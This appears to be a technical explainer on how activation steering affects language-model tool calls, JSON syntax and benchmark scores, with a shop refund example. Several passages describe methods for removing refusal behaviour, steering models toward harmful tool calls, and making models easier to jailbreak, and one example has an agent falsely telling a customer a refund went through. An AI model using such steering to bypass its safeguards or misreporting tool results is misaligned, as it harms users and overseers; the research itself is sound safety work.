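# Side effects of activation steering on tool calls and agent task performance

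## What does activation steering do, and what is a structured tool call?

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. It leaves the weights and the prompt unchanged. Researchers have used steering to make models more polite or cheerful, or to make them refuse requests more or less often. They have mostly judged the results on chat, where a reader can ignore an odd word.

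The same models also write tool calls, which are machine-readable requests to run a named function with given arguments, for example to look up an order or pay a refund. A program reads each call, and one missing quotation mark can make it unreadable. An agent is a model running in a loop that carries out these calls and feeds the results back to the model. Steering an agent to sound friendlier therefore also changes the computation that writes its tool calls.

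### The residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. This running vector is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) steers Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

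Write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the vector at position $i$ as it enters layer $\ell$. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, give the work of one layer as two additions:

$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Attention combines information from the current position and earlier ones. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the newest position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks a token. The model generates both the word "sorry" and the bracket that closes a piece of JSON this way.

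Layers add to the residual stream and don't overwrite it, so a change made there tends to persist. The 2026 paper *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* explains that steering is possible because an edit at one layer carries forward to every later layer.

### Adding a vector

The basic operation fits on one line:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and position, $v$ is the steering vector, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The remaining layers process $h'$ as they would have processed $h$. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the behaviour in the opposite direction.

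Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced this form of the method, which they called activation addition, in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the scaled difference to the model's activations while it processed a new prompt. With this steering, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

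The effect of steering depends heavily on the layer where it is applied. Turner and colleagues tested a vector for the topic of weddings at different layers of GPT-2-XL, a small model by present standards. The vector worked at the first layer, worked best around layer 6, and became less effective at later layers. At the best layer, more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. Later experiments often use deeper layers. Braun used layer 13 of 32, and *Steering Awareness* (2025) used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

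The strength $\alpha$ is harder to compare across papers, because the size of the change also depends on the length of $v$. *Steering Awareness* does not rescale its vectors, while *Angular Steering* (2025) gives the formula with a direction scaled to length 1. If the raw vector has length 20, $\alpha = 1$ under the first convention moves the activation as far as $\alpha = 20$ under the second.

The same $v$ at the same $\alpha$ can affect the output differently, depending on the activation it is added to and on what the later layers then compute. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) makes this point about steering in general. A vector that swaps one adjective for another in a sentence may have no effect, or a quite different one, inside an order number.

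### Where the vector comes from

One pair of prompts gives a rough vector, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more ways than sentiment. The usual remedy is to average over many pairs, a refinement known as contrastive activation addition. Braun describes the recipe for a vector that favours short-sighted choices. Each example is a multiple-choice question, such as whether to take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, with the answer letter already filled in. One copy carries the short-sighted letter and the other carries the patient one. The experimenter runs the model on both copies, records the residual stream at the answer letter, and subtracts. With $a_n^+$ and $a_n^-$ for the two recordings from pair $n$, the steering vector is

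$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(a_n^+ - a_n^-\big)$$

which equals the average of the positive recordings minus the average of the negative ones. Braun used 250 pairs per vector. Whatever the two copies share, such as the topic and the wording of the question, cancels out. Whatever differs consistently between them stays in.

The examples don't have to come in matched pairs, because the method uses only the two averages. *Steering Awareness* contrasts a prompt asking about a concept with 152 neutral words.

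Suppose a shop's customer-service agent sounds curt. Its developers collect a few hundred customer questions and write two replies to each, one warm and one flat. They record the model's activations on both sets of replies and subtract the flat average from the warm average to get a "warmth" vector. All the examples are replies to customers, and none contains a tool call.

### Removing a direction

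The main alternative to adding a vector is directional ablation, which removes the part of an activation that lies along a given direction. With $\hat r$ for that direction, scaled to length 1, the formula is

$$h' = h - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} h$$

The product $\hat r^{\top} h$ measures how far $h$ extends along $\hat r$, and the formula subtracts that multiple of $\hat r$ from $h$. A two-dimensional example with $\hat r = (1, 0)$ shows how this differs from addition. Ablation turns both $(3, 4)$ and $(-1, 4)$ into $(0, 4)$, while adding $2\hat r$ turns them into $(5, 4)$ and $(1, 4)$. Addition moves every activation by the same amount, but ablation moves each one by the amount needed to make its component along $\hat r$ zero. Zhu and Zhu therefore treat ablation as a kind of addition whose strength depends on the activation.

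Ablation is best known from work on safety training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues used it at every layer and token position to stop chat models from refusing harmful requests. Ablation has no strength setting, which *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) counts as a limitation. The same paper warns that ablation isn't guaranteed to produce an activation the later layers can use, and gives the example of Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, which produced nonsense under ablation. That model is a recurrent network, not a transformer, so it is weak evidence about the models most agents run on.

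### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

Neither formula specifies which token positions receive the edit. This matters because of the order in which a model works.

First comes the prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. At each layer, attention computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, and the serving software stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Then comes decoding, in which the model writes its output one token at a time. Each new token produces a query $q$, and attention compares the query with every stored key $k_j$ to decide how much of the matching value to take. With $u_j$ for the values, since $v$ is already in use, the output of one attention head is

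$$o = \frac{\sum_j w_j u_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q^{\top}k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key.

Steering during prefill changes the activations at the prompt tokens, which changes their keys and values in every layer after the steered one. These keys and values stay in the cache, and the model attends to them as it generates the rest of its output. An agent's prompt includes its tool descriptions, so steering the whole prompt also changes how the model represents those descriptions.

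Steering during decoding edits each new token's activations as the model processes that token. This directly shifts the prediction of the next token and alters the key and value stored for later tokens to use, but it leaves the prompt's stored keys and values unchanged. Steering at every position changes those too. Editing the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and MLP outputs together, so its effect on attention is hard to isolate. This is partly why *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) concentrates on steering only the queries.

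The final prompt token is part of the prefill, but the model also predicts the first token of the reply from it. The experiments in *Steering Awareness* apply the vector only at this token, whereas Braun applies it at every generation step. The same $v$ can have different effects in these two settings, although Zhu and Zhu found, in tests that included a politeness direction, that steering only the final prompt token often keeps much of the effect of steering throughout.

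### The parts of a tool call

A tool call starts well before the model writes anything. The developer first describes each tool in a schema, which gives the tool's name, its purpose, its arguments and the types and values they may take. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, lists issuing refunds among the things a tool might do, and the shop's agent has a tool of that kind, `refund_order(order_id, amount)`. Its schema might look like this:

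```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund all or part of an order the customer has paid for.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "Sum to refund, in pounds"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The software inserts this description into the prompt, in a syntax the model was trained on. The model then processes it as ordinary tokens, with their keys and values in the cache.

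Suppose a customer writes that the kettle in order A-1047 arrived cracked. The agent, steered with the warmth vector, answers:

> I'm so sorry your kettle arrived cracked! I'll refund the full £38.50 right away.

In the same turn it writes a call. Between an opening and a closing marker stands this line:

```json
{"name": "refund_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1047", "amount": 38.50}}
```

To the model this is all one stream of tokens. The readers differ:

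| Part of the output | In the refund example | Who or what reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Message | "I'm so sorry your kettle arrived cracked! …" | The customer |
| Opening marker | A tag or special token that announces a call | The parser |
| Punctuation | Braces, quotation marks, colons, commas | The parser |
| Keys | `name`, `arguments`, `order_id`, `amount` | The parser and the schema check |
| Function name | `refund_order` | The shop's software, to find the function |
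| Argument values | `A-1047`, `38.50` | The refund function |
| Closing marker | A tag or special token that ends the call | The parser |

The message is a natural-language span that could be worded in dozens of ways. The markers, punctuation and keys are structural tokens, and very few choices work at most of those positions. The function name and argument values can be well formed but still wrong. If steering changed the amount in the message to "nearly £40", the customer would still understand it, but a similar change in the call would pay out the wrong sum without causing a parsing error.

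Models write tool calls in different formats. Qwen's *Function Calling* recommends the Hermes style shown above, a JSON object between two tags, for its Qwen3 models. The harmony format, which OpenAI documents for its open-weight gpt-oss models, puts the function name in a header before JSON that contains only the arguments, and ends the call with a special stop token. The example in Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4* isn't standard JSON, because its keys have no quotation marks and a special token replaces the quotation marks around text values. Other models write the call as a line of Python. A steering result from one format may not carry over to another, because the tokens that steering could disrupt are different.

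The parser is the program that finds the call in the model's output and extracts the name and arguments. vLLM is a widely used program for running models, and its *Tool Calling* documentation lists separate parsers for more than a dozen model families. When the model is free to choose whether to call a tool and no tool has the "strict" option on, vLLM doesn't constrain the output, and the parser extracts calls from the raw text, so arguments are occasionally malformed. With the strict option on, vLLM uses constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema. Qwen also warns developers to expect some calls that no parser can read. These failures happen without steering, so any measurement of the damage from steering needs the unsteered model's failure rate for comparison.

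Text for people and text for programs overlap more than the refund example suggests. OpenAI's guide includes a sample function, `send_email`, that takes a recipient and a body. A person will read the body, but it is sent as a JSON string, which an unescaped quotation mark would end early. Reasoning models also write working notes before they answer. The harmony format puts these notes in one channel, the final reply in a second, and function calls in a third. The third channel also holds short announcements for the user, so the channel label alone doesn't show whether a person or a program will read the text.

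### The agent loop

A model can only request a tool call. The developer's code has to run the tool and add the result to the conversation, according to Hugging Face's *Tool use*. OpenAI divides the exchange into five steps. The application first sends the model a request along with the available tools. The model returns a call. The application runs the function, then sends a second request containing the result. Finally, the model replies to the user or makes another call.

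In the shop, the refund function might return `{"status": "refunded", "amount": 38.50}`. The software adds this to the conversation under a role reserved for tools, and the agent then tells the customer that the refund has been issued. A real case would probably take separate rounds to find the order, check the returns policy, issue the refund and perhaps send an email. The agent scaffold consists of the prompt format, the tool descriptions and the code that runs this loop.

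Each round adds to the model's message history. In Qwen's printed message lists, the user's question, the calls and their results all stay in the next request, so text that a steered model wrote in round one is part of the prompt in round two.

The effect of a setting like "steer during decoding only" therefore depends on whether the server keeps its cache between rounds. If it does, the tokens of the first call still have the keys and values that steering altered. If it discards the cache, it processes the same text again as part of the prompt, without steering, and the first round's steering affects later rounds only through the wording of the call. So two installations with the same model, vector and strength can behave differently from the second request onward.

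## In what ways can a steered tool call fail, and how is each failure counted?

The customer with the cracked kettle gets a refund only if a whole chain of steps works. Steering can break any of them, and each has its own rate:

| Step | A failure in the refund case | Rate to report |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a call when the task needs one | The agent writes "I'll refund the full £38.50 right away" and stops there | Tasks with a call, out of all tasks that need one |
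| Parse | The last brace is missing | Calls that parse, out of calls issued |
| Fit the schema | `amount` holds the text `"£38.50"` instead of a number | Calls that fit, out of calls that parse |
| Name the right tool | The call goes to `issue_voucher`, and the customer gets shop credit | Calls to the right tool, out of calls that fit the schema |
| Carry the right values | `amount` is 385.0 | Calls with correct values, out of calls to the right tool |
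| Use the result | The tool returns an error, and the agent tells the customer the money is on its way | Results the agent uses correctly, out of results returned |
| Finish the task | The refund goes through, but the agent never sends the confirmation email that the shop requires | Completed tasks, out of all tasks |

Call validity measures whether a call parses and fits the schema. Task success depends on every step of the task. Making a call when none is needed is a separate error, as when a customer asks how refunds work and the agent issues one. The rate of this error must be measured on tasks that need no call.

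Existing lists of errors cover parts of the tool-calling process. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes ToolScan, a scheme with seven error types: too few calls, repeated calls, invented function names, invalid formatting, and wrong argument names, types or values. None of them covers what the agent does with the result. *ToolFailBench* (2026) does, with one label for ignoring the returned data and another for adding data that the tool never returned. But its "tool-skip" label applies whenever the model produces no valid, executed call, so a refund call that was never written and one with a missing brace get the same label. A steering test needs to count these separately, because a missing call suggests that the vector made the model reluctant to act, while a missing brace suggests that it damaged the syntax.

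### Broken calls that look like missing calls

The serving software can hide the same difference. Wang and Sang (2026) point out in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* that a server may return a normal response with an empty list of calls whether the model wrote no call or wrote one that the parser couldn't read.

Without steering, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct scored 0.00 on simple Python calls in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark of function-calling accuracy, when run with the prompt template and parser documented for the wider Qwen2.5 family. It scored 0.96 with a template and parser made for the Coder version. In a test of 200 requests, replacing only the template or only the parser recovered no calls, while replacing both recovered 196. A separate program extracted 97 calls that fit the schema from the 100 responses behind the zero score, and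 92 of them passed BFCL's official check, so most of the responses scored as failures contained correct calls.

A vector that led a model to wrap its calls in slightly different markers could produce the same zero. This would still be a failure, because the shop's customer would get no refund, but a more tolerant parser might fix it without changing the vector. A steering test should therefore use the same template and parser with and without the vector, and keep the model's raw text for checking.

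### The denominator

Steering can appear to help or to harm depending on which cases go into the denominator. In the invented example below, each of 100 tasks needs exactly one call, and every call that parses also fits its schema.

| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that need a call | 100 | 100 |
| Calls issued | 95 | 70 |
| Calls that parse | 93 | 70 |
| Tasks completed | 80 | 58 |
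| Validity among issued calls | 97.9% | 100% |
| Task success | 80% | 58% |

Someone who reported only validity among issued calls would conclude that steering had improved the syntax. Meanwhile task success fell by 22 points. Task success is the product of three rates:

$$P(\text{done}) = P(\text{issued}) \times P(\text{parses}\mid\text{issued}) \times P(\text{done}\mid\text{parses})$$

The product of the three rates is 0.95 × 0.979 × 0.860 = 0.80 for the unsteered model and 0.70 × 1.00 × 0.829 = 0.58 for the steered model. Nearly all of the drop comes from the first rate. If the steered model had issued 95 calls and kept its other two rates, it would have completed about 79 tasks.

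The rise in validity may not be real either. The two rates come from different sets of tasks, because the steered model made no call on 30 of them. If those 30 include the harder tasks where the unsteered model made its two broken calls, validity would rise even if the steered model writes calls no better. Comparing validity only on tasks where both versions made a call removes much of this problem.

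In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) score the decision to call a tool separately from the validity of the calls. When they steered Qwen2.5-1.5B with a random vector as a control, all 18 calls it issued were well formed, but it made a successful call on only 9.4% of the prompts that needed one. The perfect format rate doesn't reflect this failure because it covers only the calls the model issued. The random vector wasn't the main cause, since the unsteered model issued a call on only 11.5% of those prompts. The paper also gives two format rates for its main method at one strength, 94.9% and 88%. The first is 37 out of 39 calls. No whole number of calls out of 39 gives 88%, so the second figure either has a different denominator or is a mistake.

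Crashed runs can also go uncounted. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard's package page describes an option that skips any task missing from the results file and computes accuracy on the rest. If a steered model kept running until it hit a limit and the experimenter's script saved no result, that option would leave the failure out of the score.

When a task needs several calls, failure rates also look lower per call than per task. If calls fail independently and the agent can't retry, five calls that are each 98% likely to be valid will all be valid 90% of the time. If each is 95% likely to be valid, that falls to 77%.

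### Controls

Most of the models tested in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) consistently made errors in argument values and types even without steering. The basic control is therefore an unsteered run with the same tasks, prompts, decoding settings and random seeds.

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) steered models with vectors derived from unsafe tool calls, such as a call that filters out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They set a good example for other studies by comparing each steered response with the unsteered response to the same scenario, in the same language and with the same seed.

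Any steering vector can disturb a model if it is large enough, whatever concept it is meant to represent. The usual check is to add random vectors of the same length at the same layer. If these break as many tool calls as the warmth vector does, the problem is the vector's length, and a different way of deriving the warmth vector won't help.

Random vectors may be too easy a comparison, though. In Llama-3.1-70B, the main vector that Bonás and colleagues tested raised the rate of unsafe calls by 27.5 points, while random vectors changed the rate by at most 1.63 points in the larger models. But a vector made from shuffled labels, which no longer recorded which examples were unsafe, raised the rate by 46.5 points. The comparison with random vectors therefore doesn't show that the main vector's effect came from what it had captured about unsafe calls. A likely reason is that a vector built from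 real activations points along directions in which the model's activations normally vary, even when the labels are wrong, while a random vector mostly doesn't. The equivalent control for the shop would be a vector built from the same replies with the "warm" and "flat" labels shuffled.

A test should also compare the damage with the change in tone at several strengths, because a vector can look harmless when it is too weak to do anything. Bonás and colleagues tried six magnitudes from 0.25 to 8, in units of the usual spread of the model's activations along a reference direction, and rejected those that broke preset limits on output quality. They picked the strength on 17 scenarios and measured the final effects on 40 others. Using the same scenarios for both would have favoured whichever strength happened to do well on them by luck.

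### How many cases are enough

If $n$ independent scenarios give a rate $p$, the standard error of that rate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 scenarios and a rate of 40%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 / 50} \approx 0.07$, or 7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 26% and 54%. The difference between two such rates, measured on separate sets of scenarios, has a standard error of about 10 points, so even a drop of nearly 20 points could be due to chance. Reducing the standard error of a single rate to 2 points takes 600 scenarios.

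Repeating a scenario with new seeds or in translation adds less information than a new scenario would. Bonás and colleagues collected 800 responses for each main condition, but these came from 40 scenarios in 19 families of related requests. At a rate of 40%, the standard error would be 1.7 percentage points for 800 independent cases and 11 for 19. The actual standard error depends on how similar the responses within a family are, and Bonás and colleagues estimate it by resampling whole families.

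Running both versions on the same tasks helps because most tasks are easy or hard for both. McNemar's test uses only the tasks whose outcome changed. In the invented example, suppose steering turned 26 successes into failures and 4 failures into successes, a net loss of 22. If steering had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 26 to 4 would occur about 6 times in 100,000.

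A conversation can pass in one run and fail in another even when nothing relevant has changed. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, compared runs of the same open models on BFCL's 800 multi-turn conversations under conditions that turned out to have no measurable effect. Between 22 and 147 verdicts changed per model, although the sampling temperature was close to zero. They attribute this to the serving software, which gives slightly different results when it processes requests in batches, and to long reasoning, which amplifies the differences. Qwen3-8B had the most changes, with 76 conversations going from fail to pass and 71 from pass to fail, a net change of 0.6 points. A steering study that looked only at the 71 new failures could easily mistake them for damage caused by steering. Running the unsteered model twice shows how many changes to expect without steering.

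### What BFCL scores and what it leaves out

BFCL is in its fourth version, V4, which LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a third-party tracker, still listed as current on 26 October 2026. The first two versions test single requests, V3 added conversations of several turns, and V4 added web search and memory. These two "agentic" parts together count for 40% of the overall score, and the multi-turn part counts for 30%. The remaining 30% is split equally among single requests with expert-written functions, single requests with functions from companies and users, and cases where the model should not call anything. *bfcl guide*, another third-party page, gives the same weights and adds that V4's format-sensitivity test doesn't count towards the total. A study that runs only some categories can't use the overall score, because the software enters the missing ones as zero.

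*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a check for single requests that doesn't run the function. It breaks the call into a syntax tree, which separates the function name from the arguments, and compares that tree with a reference. *UniACE* (2026) restates the rules as instructions for a judging model, and under them a call fails if it has an argument the reference lacks. The check therefore covers most of the chain, from issuing the call to its values, but gives one verdict for all of it. *Switchcraft* (2026) gives examples of some correct calls that the check rejects.

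Bonás and colleagues used a subset of 914 BFCL cases, all of which require a call, so their BFCL score can reflect lost or broken calls but not needless ones.

The multi-turn part has 800 conversations, which run against eight simulated services, such as a file system and a trading account. After each user turn, the checker compares the state of the services with the state that the reference calls produce, and looks for the results of those calls among the model's results. A conversation fails if any turn fails. The checker ignores the wording of the replies, so an agent that correctly refunded £38.50 but told the customer it had refunded £48.50 would pass.

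Kovalenko and Redchych read the checker's code and found other gaps. The software silently drops any step it can't decode, so a broken call again looks like a missing one. Extra calls don't lower the score if the end state is right. When the two researchers also counted as failures any conversations with repeated writes or with unrequested calls that delete data, move money or reach other people, Llama-xLAM-2-8B's score on the base category fell from 77.0 to 62.5.

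The simulated user follows a script and never answers questions, so a model that asks for permission and waits fails any turn where the reference makes a call. If steering makes an agent more considerate, it might ask "Would you like me to refund the full amount?" and lose points even though it wrote no bad calls.

In two of BFCL's four multi-turn categories, the model is supposed to ask a question on one turn because a value or a function is missing. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that the checker skips that turn. The paper scored the decision separately, averaging how often a model acts when it has what it needs and how often it holds back when it doesn't, so a model that always acts gets 50%. When a short instruction to act and not ask questions was added to gpt-5.4's prompt, its BFCL score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, while its decision accuracy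 moved by 1.1 points, well within the margin of error. This test used a prompt, but a steering vector that makes a model more likely to act could probably raise the score in the same way. *RealControlBench* (2026) keeps BFCL's checks and has a second model judge the response on the skipped turn.

Liu and Han also report that *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of four tool-calling benchmarks including BFCL, found an 18.5% disagreement rate between automatic scorers and human reviewers. Scoring errors largely cancel in a comparison if they affect steered and unsteered runs equally, but they may not if they depend on how readily a model acts or asks, since steering can change that.

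## Does steering break JSON and function-call syntax?

Steering can break JSON, but the effect varies widely between experiments. In a test on a very small model, steering cut the share of valid JSON from 86.8% to 24.4%. In a larger study, on models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, it changed accuracy on function calls by less than 3 percentage points. Neither experiment used a tone vector. They also differ in their models, their vectors and how the researchers chose the steering strength, so the gap could have several causes.

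### A vector meant to improve JSON

Panahi (2026), in *From Golden Gate Bridge to Broken JSON*, aimed to improve the JSON written by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 494 million parameters and 24 layers. The model had to find personal details in a text and list them as JSON objects, each containing the words found and a label such as "email". Without steering or training for the task, it wrote valid JSON on 86.8% of 500 test samples. But it rarely found the right details, and its F1, a score that penalises both missed and wrong items, was 7.7%.

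Panahi made the vector from 100 pairs of outputs. One output in each pair was well-formed JSON with the correct details, and the other was malformed or had the wrong details. The vector was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of output, and Panahi added it to the residual stream at layers 12 to 15 during generation. Valid JSON fell by 62.4 points to 24.4%, and F1 fell to 1.5%. With 500 samples, the standard error of each validity rate is 2 points or less, so chance can't explain the drop in valid JSON.

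The article prints this sample of steered output:

```
[{"text: john@example.com, label": email}, {text": John Doe, "label: name}
```

The words are right and in the right order, but 12 of the 16 quotation marks and the closing bracket are missing. A JSON parser would reject the list, although a person could still read it.

Panahi then tried steering models that had been through fine-tuning on the task:

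| Layers trained | Steering | Valid JSON |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 15 | None | 67.4% |
| 12 to 15 | During generation | 42.2% |
| All | None | 96.6% |
| All | During generation | 36.8% |
| All | During training | 31.6% |

The article compares all the steered models with the 67.4% in the top row, which gives a loss of 30.6 points for the fully trained model steered during generation and 35.8 points for steering during training. The proper comparison is with the same fully trained model unsteered, which scores 96.6%. The losses are then 59.8 and 65.0 points, so the model that had learned the format best also lost the most.

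This is a community article about one very small model. Panahi tried strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 but doesn't say which one gave 24.4%. There was no random-vector control, so the damage may have come from the size of the added vector rather than its direction. Some figures are estimates, including the "~70%" valid JSON for an earlier attempt that wrote the vector permanently into the model's attention biases.

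Panahi's explanation is that steering moves a model along a scale of meaning, such as formality, but valid JSON requires tracking which quotes and brackets are open, and a fixed vector can't do that. This is conjecture, since none of the experiments examined how the model tracks open brackets. It might explain why the vector failed to add the missing punctuation, but not why it removed punctuation the model had been getting right.

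A follow-up experiment tested vectors for formality, technical vocabulary and helpfulness at the same layers. Formality, measured by reading grade, barely changed (11.78 to 11.82), and technical vocabulary didn't change either. Helpfulness rose from 1.84 to 2.18 on a five-point scale, but the p-value of 0.042 is weak evidence because the experiment tested three vectors at several strengths each. Panahi didn't measure how these vectors affected JSON.

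### A JSON vector that worked

If steering could never help with syntax, the next result would be hard to explain. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, also made a JSON vector, but from a different contrast. They ran each request with and without an added instruction to answer in JSON, recorded the activations at the last prompt token, and averaged the differences. They also let the strength vary with the activation. With $u$ for the direction scaled to length 1, and $\bar z$ for the average component along $u$ on prompts that contained the instruction, the edit is

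$$h' = h + (\bar z - u^{\top}h)\,u$$

Multiplying both sides by $u^{\top}$ gives $u^{\top}h' = \bar z$, so every activation ends up with the same component along $u$, the typical value when someone has asked for JSON. Directional ablation is the special case $\bar z = 0$. An activation whose component already equals $\bar z$ is left unchanged, whereas Panahi's vector shifted every activation by the same amount.

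On 100 prompts per model, steering raised the rate of valid JSON from 61% to 74% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 63% to 69% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 69% to 81% in Gemma-7B-it. A 6-point gain on 100 prompts could easily be chance, but all three models improved. Steering can therefore make a model more likely to produce valid JSON, though the steered rates of 69% to 81% are still far too low for an agent. Xiong and colleagues found that the vector also made the models easier to jailbreak.

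### Steering away from harmful tool calls

The best evidence on function calls comes from *PRISM*, in which Bonás and colleagues steered with vectors derived from unsafe tool calls. For each harmful request they sampled four responses and had other models judge whether a response contained a harmful call. This gave each request $i$ a fraction $z_i$ of unsafe responses. With $A_i$ for the activation at the last prompt token, $\bar z$ now for the average fraction and $N$ for the number of requests, the direction within one language is

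$$\tilde d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar z)\,A_i$$

If the average fraction is 0.25, a request with two unsafe responses out of four gets a weight of +0.25, and one with none gets −0.25. The formula is a graded version of the difference between two averages. The results from five languages were summed, and the total was scaled to length 1.

They then added the vector at a single layer, at every prompt and output token. A negative strength steers the model away from harmful calls. The vectors came from three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. A linear map, fitted on harmless requests, transferred each vector to a larger model of the same family.

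The table shows the results of steering away from harmful calls. "Violations" are responses with a valid, consequential call that advanced the harmful request. The last column is the change in accuracy on the study's 914 BFCL cases.

| Model | Strength | Violations, unsteered → steered | Change in violations (points) | Change in BFCL accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4 | 69.5% → 42.8% | −26.51 | −2.52 |
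| Llama-3.1-70B | −4 | 48.4% → 13.0% | −35.15 | 0.00 |
| Ministral-3-8B | −0.25 | 20.6% → 14.6% | −6.01 | −0.44 |
| Ministral-3-14B | −1 | 18.6% → 10.9% | −7.65 | −0.77 |

The changes in violations don't exactly match the rates because they use only pairs in which both responses had a usable label. The two Qwen models have no rows because they made no consequential calls in the validation runs, so there was nothing to reduce. Bonás and colleagues also steered all six models towards harmful calls. Across every vector they selected, in both directions, BFCL accuracy changed by between −2.84 and +1.20 points.

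Steering appears to reduce violations in Llama-3.1-70B with no downside, but the size of the reduction depends on the judge. Violations fell by 12.4 points with Grok 4.5 as the judge and by 38.6 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The BFCL figure doesn't depend on the choice of judge, since it comes from BFCL's official checker.

Steering probably reduces Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy slightly. It turned 35 correct answers into wrong ones and 12 wrong answers into correct ones, so the total correct fell from 834 to 811. If steering had no effect, a split that uneven would happen about once in 1,000 tries. The number of responses with a call fell only from 911 to 903, so missing or unreadable calls can account for at most 8 of the net loss of 23. The other 15 or more had the wrong function or arguments. In the shop, such an error would be a refund call that parses but pays the wrong amount.

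Both Llama models wrote their BFCL calls as Python, not JSON. A Python call such as `refund_order(order_id="A-1047", amount=38.50)` has fewer quotation marks and braces to get wrong than the same call in JSON. The Qwen and Ministral models used their native tool formats.

Broken syntax could also have made the safety results look better than they were. A harmful call counts as a violation only if it is technically valid, so a vector that garbled every call would have a violation rate of zero. The researchers limited this risk by rejecting steering strengths that garbled too many calls.

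### How the selection rule kept the cost small

Before the final test, Bonás and colleagues rejected any steering strength that lowered BFCL accuracy by more than 5 points on 86 validation cases. They also rejected a strength if any of four failure rates rose by more than 5 points: malformed output, truncated output, calls that didn't parse or named an unknown tool, and text with heavy repetition or unprintable characters. They then chose the smallest passing strength whose effect was within one standard error of the best.

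Screening vectors this way makes sense for a product, but it partly explains why the drops in BFCL accuracy are small. A vector that broke 20% of calls at one strength would have appeared in the final results at a lower strength or not at all. The screen is also fairly coarse. A vector passes if it loses no more than four of the 86 cases, and the standard error at about 91% accuracy is 3 points.

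The appendix plots the change in valid consequential calls on harmful requests at the rejected strengths. These curves don't measure BFCL accuracy, so they don't show how quickly ordinary function calls break beyond the chosen strength.

The random and shuffled-label controls give a better idea of steering's effect, because Bonás and colleagues did not screen them. Each control had the same length as the main vector and acted at the same layer. The table gives the change in BFCL accuracy, in points, for each.

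| Model and strength | Main vector | Three random vectors | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, +8 | −2.84 | −10.83, −14.00, −19.37 | −15.97 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, +8 | −2.19 | −3.83, −4.27, −7.33 | −25.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, −4 | −2.52 | −0.44, −1.09, −0.77 | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, −4 | 0.00 | −0.11, +0.11, +0.11 | +0.33 |

In the Qwen models, a push of this size in an arbitrary direction did serious damage. The main vector did not, probably for two reasons. First, the researchers would have rejected this strength if it had done that much damage in validation. Second, the vector pushed the Qwen models towards harmful calls, and in Qwen3.5-9B it pointed in almost exactly the same direction as a vector for making any call at all (cosine similarity 0.997). A push towards calling tools does little harm on a test where every case needs a call. The BFCL scores don't show how many of the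 controls' failures were missing calls and how many were broken ones.

In the Llama models, the random vectors had almost no effect, and in the 8B model the main vector did more damage than any random vector. A vector length that is safe in one model family can therefore be harmful in another. Steering strengths aren't directly comparable between families because their units depend on the model.

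One comparison suggests that steering itself, rather than the new behaviour, causes the drop in BFCL accuracy. The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples of harmful calls using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Violations rose by 61 points after this training and by 78 with the matching steering vector. BFCL accuracy averaged 93.7% after the training, 90.2% with steering and 92.6% with neither.

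### Calls that were actually run

The main PRISM test doesn't run the tool calls, so Bonás and colleagues also used SODA, a benchmark of 400 tasks in 16 simulated environments where the agent gets feedback from its tools over up to five rounds per user turn. They kept the steering strengths they had already chosen, and counted a run as unsafe only if a harmful call succeeded.

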